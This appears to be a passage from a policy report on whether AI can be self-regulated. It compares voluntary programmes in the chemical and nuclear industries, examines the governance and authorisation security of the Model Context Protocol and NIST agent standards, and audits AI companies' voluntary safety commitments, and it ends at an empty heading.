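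Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some existing cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish switching to them several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

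No law made the two AI companies or Cloudflare choose these earlier dates, so the episode is evidence that companies can adopt a standard quickly and voluntarily when their own systems are at risk. The evidence is limited because the companies have so far only promised to meet the dates, and they have far more money and expertise than most. A vendor quoted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) expects critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources to find the change hardest. The vendor stands to gain from selling its help, but the prediction fits the slow progress of website owners. A small clinic that delays would expose its patients' records as well as its own.

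Accountability is weaker because the companies, which consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, are withholding their methods. Secrecy is reasonable if publication would help attackers, but most organisations must then decide how much to spend on the switch without being able to judge the danger themselves.

They may also have to switch again. Shortly before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's three published standards. It found no practical way to break them, but the company was left "somewhat less confident" about them in the long run. Otto reports that experts therefore want organisations to know where they use cryptography and to be able to replace it without disrupting their work. This resembles Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies that can easily be reversed. It would be a mistake for either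 a legislature or a committee of engineers to write a rule that permanently names one algorithm.

### Which AI standards can spread without a law

Protocols for AI agents benefit each company that adopts them, as TCP/IP did. Better protection for model weights does too, because it guards the developer's own property against theft. Such standards may need free tools or a temporary push, but companies have their own reasons to keep them. Safety tests mostly don't benefit the companies that adopt them, so publishing a good one won't by itself make a reluctant company use it.

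The history of HTTPS suggests a way to change the incentives without a general statute. For AI agents, Bucknall and colleagues propose free automated security checks, default warnings when an agent connects to an unverified tool, and purchasing rules that require certificates for large organisations' most important tools. Cloud providers, app stores and insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers.

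However, private companies with this kind of power will use it mainly where it suits them. Google's browser warned users about unencrypted websites, which did not harm Google's business. It never warned them about websites that ignored Do Not Track, and Google earns most of its money from advertising. Several of the largest cloud providers now build advanced AI models or own shares in companies that do. They have good reason to insist on standards that protect their networks and customers, but less reason to enforce a safety rule that would delay their own products.

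## Statistical studies of self-regulation in other industries

Other industries have run voluntary programmes for decades, long enough for researchers to measure whether the firms that joined behaved better than those that stayed out. In these studies, programmes that relied on members' promises have mostly done badly, while those with outside audits have done better, though the evidence for audited programmes is weaker than it first appears.

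### The problem of who joins

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members and non-members would probably have behaved differently even without it. This selection bias can make a programme look better or worse than it is. Suppose firms that were already going to cut pollution by 10% a year join a programme, and firms planning cuts of 4% stay out. Even if the programme has no effect, members' annual cuts will be six percentage points larger than non-members'. But if the members would have cut only 2% without the programme, and it raised their cuts to 3%, it would still look harmful because non-members cut 4%.

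The simplest remedy is to adjust for measurable differences between firms, such as size and past pollution. Researchers can also compare each firm with itself before and after joining, which removes any difference that stays constant over time. A third method uses an instrument, which is something that makes a firm more likely to join but affects its conduct in no other way. A good instrument works rather like a coin toss that pushes some firms into the programme, but nobody can fully prove that it has no other effect on their conduct.

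### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures but set no limits on pollution. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by redesigning its production process or by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for failing to meet the codes.

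King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

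Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where one unit is roughly the typical gap between a facility's actual and expected emissions. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm's progress as a member with its own progress as a non-member, but few firms joined or left during the period, so there was little data for this comparison.

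Another comparison in the paper is more persuasive because it includes the years before the programme began, when members and non-members were cutting their total emissions at similar rates. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox found a similar gap when they compared each firm with itself over time.

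The study shows fairly well that joining Responsible Care was a poor sign that a company would clean up faster than its competitors, but it doesn't prove that membership made firms worse. The programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it and so pushed them to cut pollution, which would make members look worse by comparison. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have the same effect.

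Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion with more data, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of Responsible Care membership from a company's reasons for joining, one of their instruments used the characteristics of the company's other plants. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure does not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana.

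They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of the average decline. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because the method assumes that engineers at one plant learn nothing useful from a clean-up at another plant owned by the same company. The earlier draft, which had a smaller sample, also found smaller increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. No average result in either the draft or the later paper showed that the programme reduced pollution.

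King and Lenox suggest that membership might do harm by reducing the outside pressure on a company to spend money on cleaning up. A member accused of negligence can point to the code it follows, and membership can make careless firms look like careful ones.

The programme did better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar methods on 2,963 plants and found that the programme reduced accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

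#### Outside certification

The association later added the checks that the original programme lacked. In 2002 it replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the industry's reply to Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains that all participants had to obtain independent certification from 2005. Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

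Both pollution studies use data from before these changes. They are strong evidence against copying the original design, but they can't show how the certified programme performs.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is a standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization, which also developed OSI, published it in 1996. A facility that adopts it must review its practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limits on pollution. A firm may declare its own compliance, but certification requires an outside audit every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

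Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They first estimated each facility's likelihood of joining from factors such as its size, past violations and number of inspections. They used this estimate to correct for selection when comparing how long certified and uncertified facilities spent in breach of air pollution rules in 2000 and 2001. They concluded that certification reduced this time by about 25 days a year.

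Most of that estimate comes from the correction. Without it, certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time on average and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The correction assumes that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more likely to seek certification. That is debatable, since a plant with higher emissions may also have more equipment that could put it in breach. Potoski and Prakash report that their result does not depend on this assumption, but without it their model relies on an assumption about how unmeasured influences are distributed. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

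Other research on the standard is mixed. *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) examined American makers of transport equipment and found that the standard appeared useful for reducing on-site pollution at large firms, but less useful for small firms or off-site pollution. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues found in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance* (2016) that results differ by country and type of environmental harm, and warned that the usual instruments may not remove selection bias.

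This variation may arise partly because companies concentrate on what outsiders are likely to notice. *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* compared up to 138 countries between 1991 and 2005. A 1% increase in certification was associated with about 0.064% less sulphur dioxide but no statistically significant change in water pollution, which is harder to see. An AI developer under a similar standard might improve its scores on public safety tests while neglecting risks that appear only in its internal use of a model.

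ISO 14001 also operated alongside binding law. Potoski and Prakash found that the standard improved compliance with government rules, but they expressly declined to claim that it would work if those rules were weaker. In a later article, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), they found that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's regulations are.

### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

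The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that look for and report their own violations. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to doing this had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement was clear among facilities with good compliance records, but they found no evidence of it among those with bad records. Regulators seem to have recognised the difference, because they reduced inspections only at the facilities with good records.

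Toffel and Short attribute the weakness of many other programmes to how easy they are to join. A promise helps distinguish careful companies from careless ones only if careless companies would find it too burdensome or risky to make. The EPA advertised one waste-reduction programme as "free, voluntary, flexible", and members of another received flags, vehicle signs and motivational posters regardless of their results. Companies take a much greater risk when they report their own violations, because the regulator then knows where to look.

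Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out what makes companies keep such commitments. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were again significantly less likely to follow through.

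The finding about threats seems to conflict with Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, in which the possibility of harsher treatment gives companies a reason to cooperate. But knowing that the regulator can punish is different from being threatened directly, and a threatened company may promise whatever will end the immediate trouble. Regulators also tend to threaten companies they already distrust, so some of the difference may come from the companies rather than the threats. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

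People outside government can also inspect companies. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, an article about the research, Short says that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". For AI, journalists, academic testers and employees who report problems could do some of this work, but only if they can see what a developer is doing.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The strongest case for industry self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year, American electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to write safety criteria, train operators and inspect plants. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, written when the institute was new, puts INPO's annual budget at $11 million and describes a plan to audit every participating plant each year.

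In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) attributes a transformation in nuclear safety to this arrangement. The title refers to the companies' shared fate, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country. Well-run companies therefore had a reason to care how the worst-run ones behaved. INPO's inspection teams included experienced staff from other companies, who knew what good practice looked like and were hard to mislead.

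Insurance also gave operators a financial reason to heed INPO. The libertarian magazine Reason saw INPO as the prototype of a system in which insurers would make operators follow the best safety standards, and wanted to abolish the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The industry's own mutual insurer did come to take INPO's assessments into account.

But INPO's record is poor evidence for abolishing the regulator. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because its power to punish gave weight to INPO's advice. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered it to shut down. A trade association could hardly have ordered one of its own members to shut down a plant.

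Later assessments have also been favourable. Wolak and Taylor, who compare the regulation of nuclear and financial risk, credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. They treat it as one of several reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success and caution that some methods don't transfer easily between industries.

Researchers cannot test INPO's effect the way they tested Responsible Care's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes INPO's effect hard to isolate. The case for INPO therefore relies on detailed history and a plausible account of its incentives, rather than on data from thousands of plants like the case against the original Responsible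 Care.

### How the AI industry compares

King's article for the Tuck School lists three features of successful programmes: pressure from governments or campaigners, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. INPO had further advantages that a new programme can't simply adopt. The table compares the leading AI developers in late 2026 with the two American programmes.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Leading AI developers |
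|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms, nearly all of them members | No; about a third of facilities | Yes | Few firms, but split between rival countries |
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Partly, through reputation | Strongly | Partly; rivals may also gain customers |
| Little competition between members | No | Yes | No |
| Expert inspection of every member | No | Yes | No |
| A regulator that can stop unsafe work | Did not enforce the codes | Yes | Varies by country; no federal licence in the United States |
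| Insurers that reward safety | Not part of the programme | Yes | No industry-wide equivalent |

Competition is probably the most important difference. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had local monopolies at regulated prices. A company therefore lost little by showing a company elsewhere how to run a reactor safely, and it could not win the other company's customers if that reactor had to close. An AI developer that delays a model for extra tests may lose business to one that doesn't. It also has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret, including methods that would help its rivals make their models safer.

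AI companies share a common fate, but less so than nuclear plant operators. A disaster involving one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for reactors, but after a smaller failure, customers can switch to another model. King and Lenox point out that polluting chemical companies mainly risked their industry's reputation, which a trade association can also protect through public relations. An AI trade association would be tempted to do the same.

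The small number of leading AI developers is an advantage for self-regulation, but not if the programme covers only one country. The NRC had authority over all American nuclear utilities. No regulator has similar authority over AI developers in both the United States and China, and an American programme with strict rules would leave out some of its members' strongest competitors.

Government backing for self-regulation is uneven, even where governments have jurisdiction over AI developers. The EU can fine developers, but the United States requires no federal licence to train or release a model, so an industry body that discovered a dangerous model could not ask a licensing agency to suspend the developer's permission to operate. Antitrust law also limits trade associations' power to punish their members, which makes it harder for the industry to fill this gap itself.

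Insurers could provide some of the missing pressure. American law requires nuclear operators to carry liability insurance, but AI developers face no comparable general requirement. A legislature could create one, but insurers would need evidence of which safety practices reduce losses, and they have almost no past claims for catastrophic harms.

Inspection is easier to improve. Some developers let governments and private testers examine their models, but no organization does what INPO did for reactors and inspects all the leading companies against the same criteria. Short and Toffel's studies suggest that these inspections should not depend on a company's consent, because the companies with the worst records are the least likely to keep a promise to examine themselves.

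Public data would also help. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's weakness only because a federal law required factories, whether or not they were members, to report their emissions every year in the same form. AI has no equivalent record of incidents and safety failures. Without one, researchers would have no reliable way to tell whether a voluntary AI programme was performing as badly as Responsible Care did in its early years.

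## Who controls the technical standards for AI agents

AI companies have cooperated more readily on connecting AI agents to other software than on safety, which was the aim of self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, with little human supervision. The leading standard for these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anyone can use it, but employees of a few companies control what goes into it.

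### What an agent protocol does

An agent can't use a tool, such as a company's search engine, unless both use the same format for requests and replies. Without a common format, developers may have to write a separate connector for every pair of agent and tool, so ten agents and 100 tools could need 1,000 connectors. With a common format, each agent and each tool needs only one connector, or 110 in all.

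Under MCP, tools sit behind a server, a small program that lists the tools it offers and runs them on request. The release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) for the July version include a sample call to a tool named "search". In practice, such a call works roughly as follows:

1. A user asks the agent about otters, and the AI model picks the search tool from the server's list.
2. The agent's software sends the server a short message. It contains the protocol version, the type of request (a tool call), the tool's name ("search") and the input ("otters"). It also names the program making the request, in this case "my-app".
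3. The server runs the search. If it first needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, it replies that it requires input, and the agent's software repeats the call with the answer attached.
4. The server returns the results, and the model uses them to write its reply.

Any agent that follows MCP can send this message to any MCP server that accepts it. But a correctly formatted call can still do harm. A request to delete a customer database has much the same format as a search for otters. The message also doesn't prove who sent it, because "my-app" is a label the sender supplies.

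### From one company to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and its rival OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. That July, the project introduced its first formal governance model, which lets anyone propose a change (Model Context Protocol, 2025). On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project too (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google that lets agents communicate with each other, joined the foundation in August 2026.

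At the time of the transfer, Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, ready-made code for building with the protocol. By July 2026, monthly downloads were close to half a billion. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure of over 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. Download counts overstate the number of users because one company's automated systems may download the same kit many times.

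The number of servers is a better measure, though counts vary. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Setting up an MCP server is far easier than connecting a computer was in the 1980s, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly MCP spread than of how important it is.

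Tatipamula and Cerf argued in Communications of the ACM that people trusted the internet partly because no single company or government controlled TCP/IP. MCP partly meets that condition. Its legal home is now a Linux Foundation company, and its licence lets anyone use the specification and code for free, but control over future versions is more concentrated.

### Who makes the decisions

Bucknall and colleagues examined the charters and rules of the foundation and of MCP itself. The foundation sells membership in tiers. The platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and each appoints one person to the governing board. The charter caps the platinum tier at eight members, and these companies have filled it since the launch. Gold members together elect one board member, and silver and associate members elect none. The platinum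 members also appoint the entire technical committee, which reviews new projects, although anyone may watch the committee's meetings, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

Membership fees don't explain this distribution of seats. The Agentic AI Foundation lists platinum membership at $350,000 and gold at $200,000 for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. It launched with 18 gold members and announced 18 more in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). At those prices, the 36 gold members would together pay $7.2 million for one seat, while the platinum members would pay $2.8 million for eight. Gold members can't pay more to move up because the platinum tier is full.

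Associate membership is free for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies, but associates cannot vote. TechIntelPro lists Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, among the associates. Consumer Reports is one of the few members likely to speak for people who use agents but don't build or sell them.

For the first three years, the charter also lets each founder (Anthropic, Block and OpenAI) veto changes to the charter, new policies, a higher cap on platinum members and the admission of new projects.

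Two other Linux Foundation funds are a fairer comparison than the IETF because they are also industry consortia with paid membership tiers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation oversees software for running cloud services, and the PyTorch Foundation oversees a popular toolkit for building AI models. The table follows Bucknall and colleagues.

| Governing board | Agentic AI Foundation | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | PyTorch Foundation |
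|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | One seat each | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold members | One seat in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Four, including two whom project contributors elect | Two, including one for associate members |
| Cap on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
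| Founders' veto | Three years | None | None |

PyTorch's formula would give 36 gold members 12 seats, enough to outvote eight platinum members. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's formula would give those gold members three seats. Unlike the Agentic AI Foundation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation also has a separate advisory body for organisations that use the software but don't sell it.

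#### Control of MCP itself

The foundation's board handles budgets and new projects, while MCP's own maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. Two lead maintainers hold their posts for life unless they step down, as one of MCP's inventors has. Under Model Context Protocol's governance rules, they can veto any decision, and only they can propose changes to the rules. Such changes also need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers, currently six people, and from the Linux Foundation company that houses the project. But the lead maintainers appoint and remove the core maintainers, so the two-thirds requirement is a weak check on their power.

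Both lead maintainers of MCP work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra helped invent the protocol, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Den Delimarsky would join him as lead maintainer. All six core maintainers work for platinum members too. Under MCP's rules, people take part as individuals and no company has a reserved seat. The IETF has the same principle, but it also randomly selects the committee that chooses its leaders and lets participants petition to remove those leaders. MCP's contributors have no way to remove a lead maintainer.

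Some similar software projects give contributors more power. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with the final say, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Active contributors to Kubernetes, the best-known Cloud Native project, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that this control would let the lead maintainers favour their employer's models, block features that would help its competitors, or refuse a costly security measure. They do not claim that anyone has abused it, and they do not propose copying the IETF exactly. Developers who objected could legally copy the code and start a rival protocol, but most of the companies they would need as backers already support MCP.

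Rivalry among the platinum members offers some protection, since Google and Microsoft would object if the protocol began to favour Anthropic. But it doesn't protect outsiders from decisions that suit all eight companies.

### A possible security debt

A protocol's designers incur a security debt when they postpone protections that will be harder to add once many people depend on it. Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP may be repeating the internet's experience with this debt. MCP added authorisation as an optional feature in March 2025, to check that a program has permission to use a server. Many developers found the first method of registering programs hard to implement correctly. In a study of servers that used authorisation, 96.6% of those tested had a flaw related to that method.

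The November 2025 version of MCP moved to a better method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working. The July 2026 version marked the old method for removal, though it still works for now. This compatibility helps developers, but it also keeps the weaker method in use.

MCP also leaves much of the responsibility for security to developers and users. Under the specification, users are expected to understand and consent to what an agent does, and the maintainers of the official server directory have postponed measures such as scanning servers' code. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported a weakness in how applications start servers on a user's computer. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP and that the developers of those applications were responsible for safeguards. One proposed fix would have stopped existing local servers from starting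 until their developers updated them.

Leaving decisions to developers makes sense when they know something the protocol's designers don't. A bank, for example, is the best judge of which tools its agents need. But this approach makes less sense when thousands of small developers must each solve the same difficult problem, because many will get it wrong.

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated control could help here. Two people with the final say could impose a security fix that an open committee might debate for years. The July 2026 release, which came eight months after the previous version, offers some support. It tightened several authorisation checks and made changes that forced some developers to rewrite their software. The IETF now works much more slowly, though a young protocol like MCP also has fewer users to disrupt. Concentrated control also makes fixes faster only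 when the people in charge want them, and MCP's security policy now reflects Anthropic's position on the weakness that OX Security reported.

Bucknall and colleagues warn of a security debt but say they have not shown that MCP already has one, and they recommend studies to measure it. They also point out that many attacks work by manipulating the AI model, which a better protocol can't entirely prevent.

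### Standards from public and formal bodies

#### NIST

In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: support industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, support open-source protocols, and fund or carry out research on agent security and identity. NIST is therefore trying to help projects like MCP rather than replace them.

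By December 2026 NIST had produced guidance and drafts on agents, but nothing that binds developers. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the federal security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents take significant unauthorised actions during training or testing. They include shutting down the activity, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), released in October, continued a NIST series on how to identify and authorise agents. In November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, intended as a common vocabulary for later standards and open for comment until 18 December.

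These documents call AI "super intelligence", which President Trump made its official name in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). The change illustrates that NIST answers to an elected government, which makes it more accountable to Americans than a foundation run by companies. NIST also regularly asks for public comments. People in other countries have much less influence, and the initiative's stated purposes include "cementing U.S. dominance".

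NIST has also been fairly quick, taking eight months from the launch to the ten practices. The practices suit agents well because they deal with a specific problem, but a company that finds them inconvenient can ignore them.

#### ISO, IEC and the ITU

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Bucknall and colleagues describe much of the committee's work as relevant to agents, though not specifically about them. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements.

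Like the environmental standard ISO 14001, ISO/IEC 42001 requires procedures but sets no limit on harm. The evidence on ISO 14001 is mixed, which is a reason to expect only modest results from ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital can learn from a supplier's certificate that the supplier has a process for managing risk, but not whether the supplier's agent might delete patient records. A standard this general fits almost any organisation and will not go out of date quickly, but it gives little guidance on a particular agent. National standards bodies approve ISO's standards, so many countries have a formal say. The failure of OSI showed that giving many parties a formal say can also make a standard complicated and slow to develop.

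Formal bodies are not always late to set standards for agents. Bucknall and colleagues cite an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) document from March 2025, four months after MCP's release, that contains requirements and evaluation methods for agents built on large AI models. But they warn that formal processes may lose out to faster industry projects. The ITU's main advantage is that governments of poorer countries have a seat there, whereas no government has a vote in the Agentic AI Foundation.

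#### The IETF and AI training

In 2025, the IETF set up a working group on the narrower question of how websites can signal whether AI developers may use their content. Its task is to define a common vocabulary for these preferences and a way to attach them to web pages. With a common signal, publishers would not have to write different instructions for each developer.

The incentives resemble those of Do Not Track, because a developer that obeys the signal gives up useful training data for the publisher's benefit. The IETF's engineers are well qualified to design the signal, but writers and artists who don't attend its meetings have as much at stake in what it means. A legislature could require developers to obey it, as California requires businesses to obey Global Privacy Control.

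### Connecting agents and making them safe

Standards for connecting agents differ from standards for making them safe, even when the same organisations write both. Under the July version of MCP, a server can request the user's confirmation before carrying out an action, such as a query that would delete data. The protocol standardises how to request confirmation, whereas a safety standard would specify when an agent must request it, for example before it deletes records or spends more than a set amount.

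Companies have a strong interest in a common way for agents to ask users for confirmation, because a confirmation that only some software understands is useless. They have less interest in having agents ask often, because that annoys customers. MCP's rapid spread is therefore weak evidence of whether AI companies would agree on how cautious their products should be.

Connection standards still affect which safety rules are practical. MCP now requires many requests to carry the tool's name in a part of the message that network equipment can easily read, so a company can block a dangerous tool without inspecting the whole message. Identifying an agent's owner matters even more, because a law that makes owners liable will be hard to enforce if nobody can tell whose agent emptied a bank account.

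The Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* (October 2026) recounts a discussion among engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the software company Solo.io. It describes identity as the biggest unresolved problem. Most existing systems check a human employee slowly and carefully, then grant broad, lasting access. Agents need permission that is quick to get, narrow and easy to revoke. The engineers credited the foundation with giving competitors a neutral place to work on such problems, although all but one of them worked for companies with guaranteed seats on its board.

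Idit Levine of Solo.io worried most about agents that run outside any organisation's control. Their owners could ignore a voluntary identity standard, but banks and websites could refuse agents without a verified identity, much as browser makers pressed websites to adopt encryption.

The Agentic AI Foundation has already set up working groups on identity, on security and privacy, and on risk and regulation, each chaired by a platinum member. Company control is tolerable for the format of a search request, but harder to justify for rules on which agents people can trace and who can see what those agents do. Before the foundation settles these rules, it should at least give elected board seats to contributors and to organisations that represent users. Those seats would make its decisions more accountable, but developers could still refuse to follow them.

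## How far AI companies keep voluntary commitments

AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023, and outside groups have audited several of them. Companies have mostly kept the promises that required little of them or that customers wanted anyway. Four leading developers have weakened a far more demanding promise, to stop work if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards.

### The main pledges

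In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover:

- red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave
- sharing information about risks
- protecting model weights
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
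- marking AI-generated audio and images
- reporting publicly on what models can and can't do
- research on risks to society
- work on large problems such as climate change

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a document on how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. A typical framework sets thresholds, such as a model being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will need if a model reaches them. Anthropic had published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

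Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul pledge carries a penalty for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the White House also created no way to monitor whether companies complied. Changing the text of the White House commitments would take a new agreement between the government and the companies, but any company can stop following them. Companies can ignore the Seoul pledge just as easily. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name six companies that promised a framework and had not published one, including Europe's Mistral and China's Zhipu (Z.ai).

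A company can rewrite its safety framework at any time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 published frameworks that include a policy on updates. The company itself usually decides what to do about a breach, although California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment on model weights became three questions: whether a company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the requirement. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed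 on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, apparently because one of its tables awards Palantir full marks on this commitment while the text awards it none.)

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Reporting a model's abilities also advertises the model, so companies would probably have done it without a pledge.

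A company can score zero because it took no action or because it published no evidence of what it did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. They also have a good reason to keep some of it secret, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. However, at least one company publicly met each of the three requirements on weights, so the others could probably disclose more.

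The rubric was generous in other places. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no audio or images automatically received full scores. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms stops some abuse from being detected.

The scores can't show whether the pledges changed the companies' behaviour, because there are no comparable scores from before July 2023. A company that had for years rewarded outsiders for finding flaws got the same credit as one that started because of its pledge.

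#### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Membership may have helped, because the forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep such commitments. But this comparison has the same selection problem as the studies of Responsible Care. The members are among the leading developers, with large staffs and a strong interest in appearing responsible, and might have scored well without the forum. The commitments also suited them better. Wang and colleagues note that extra security for model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models. Companies could also earn a point on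 one of the 30 questions by belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and they did so largely through the forum.

All six members had also signed in the first round, so it is hard to separate the effect of membership from that of signing early. Inflection, the only other company in that round, scored 37%. This suggests that early signing alone doesn't explain the members' scores, though a single company is very weak evidence.

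### The AI Safety Index

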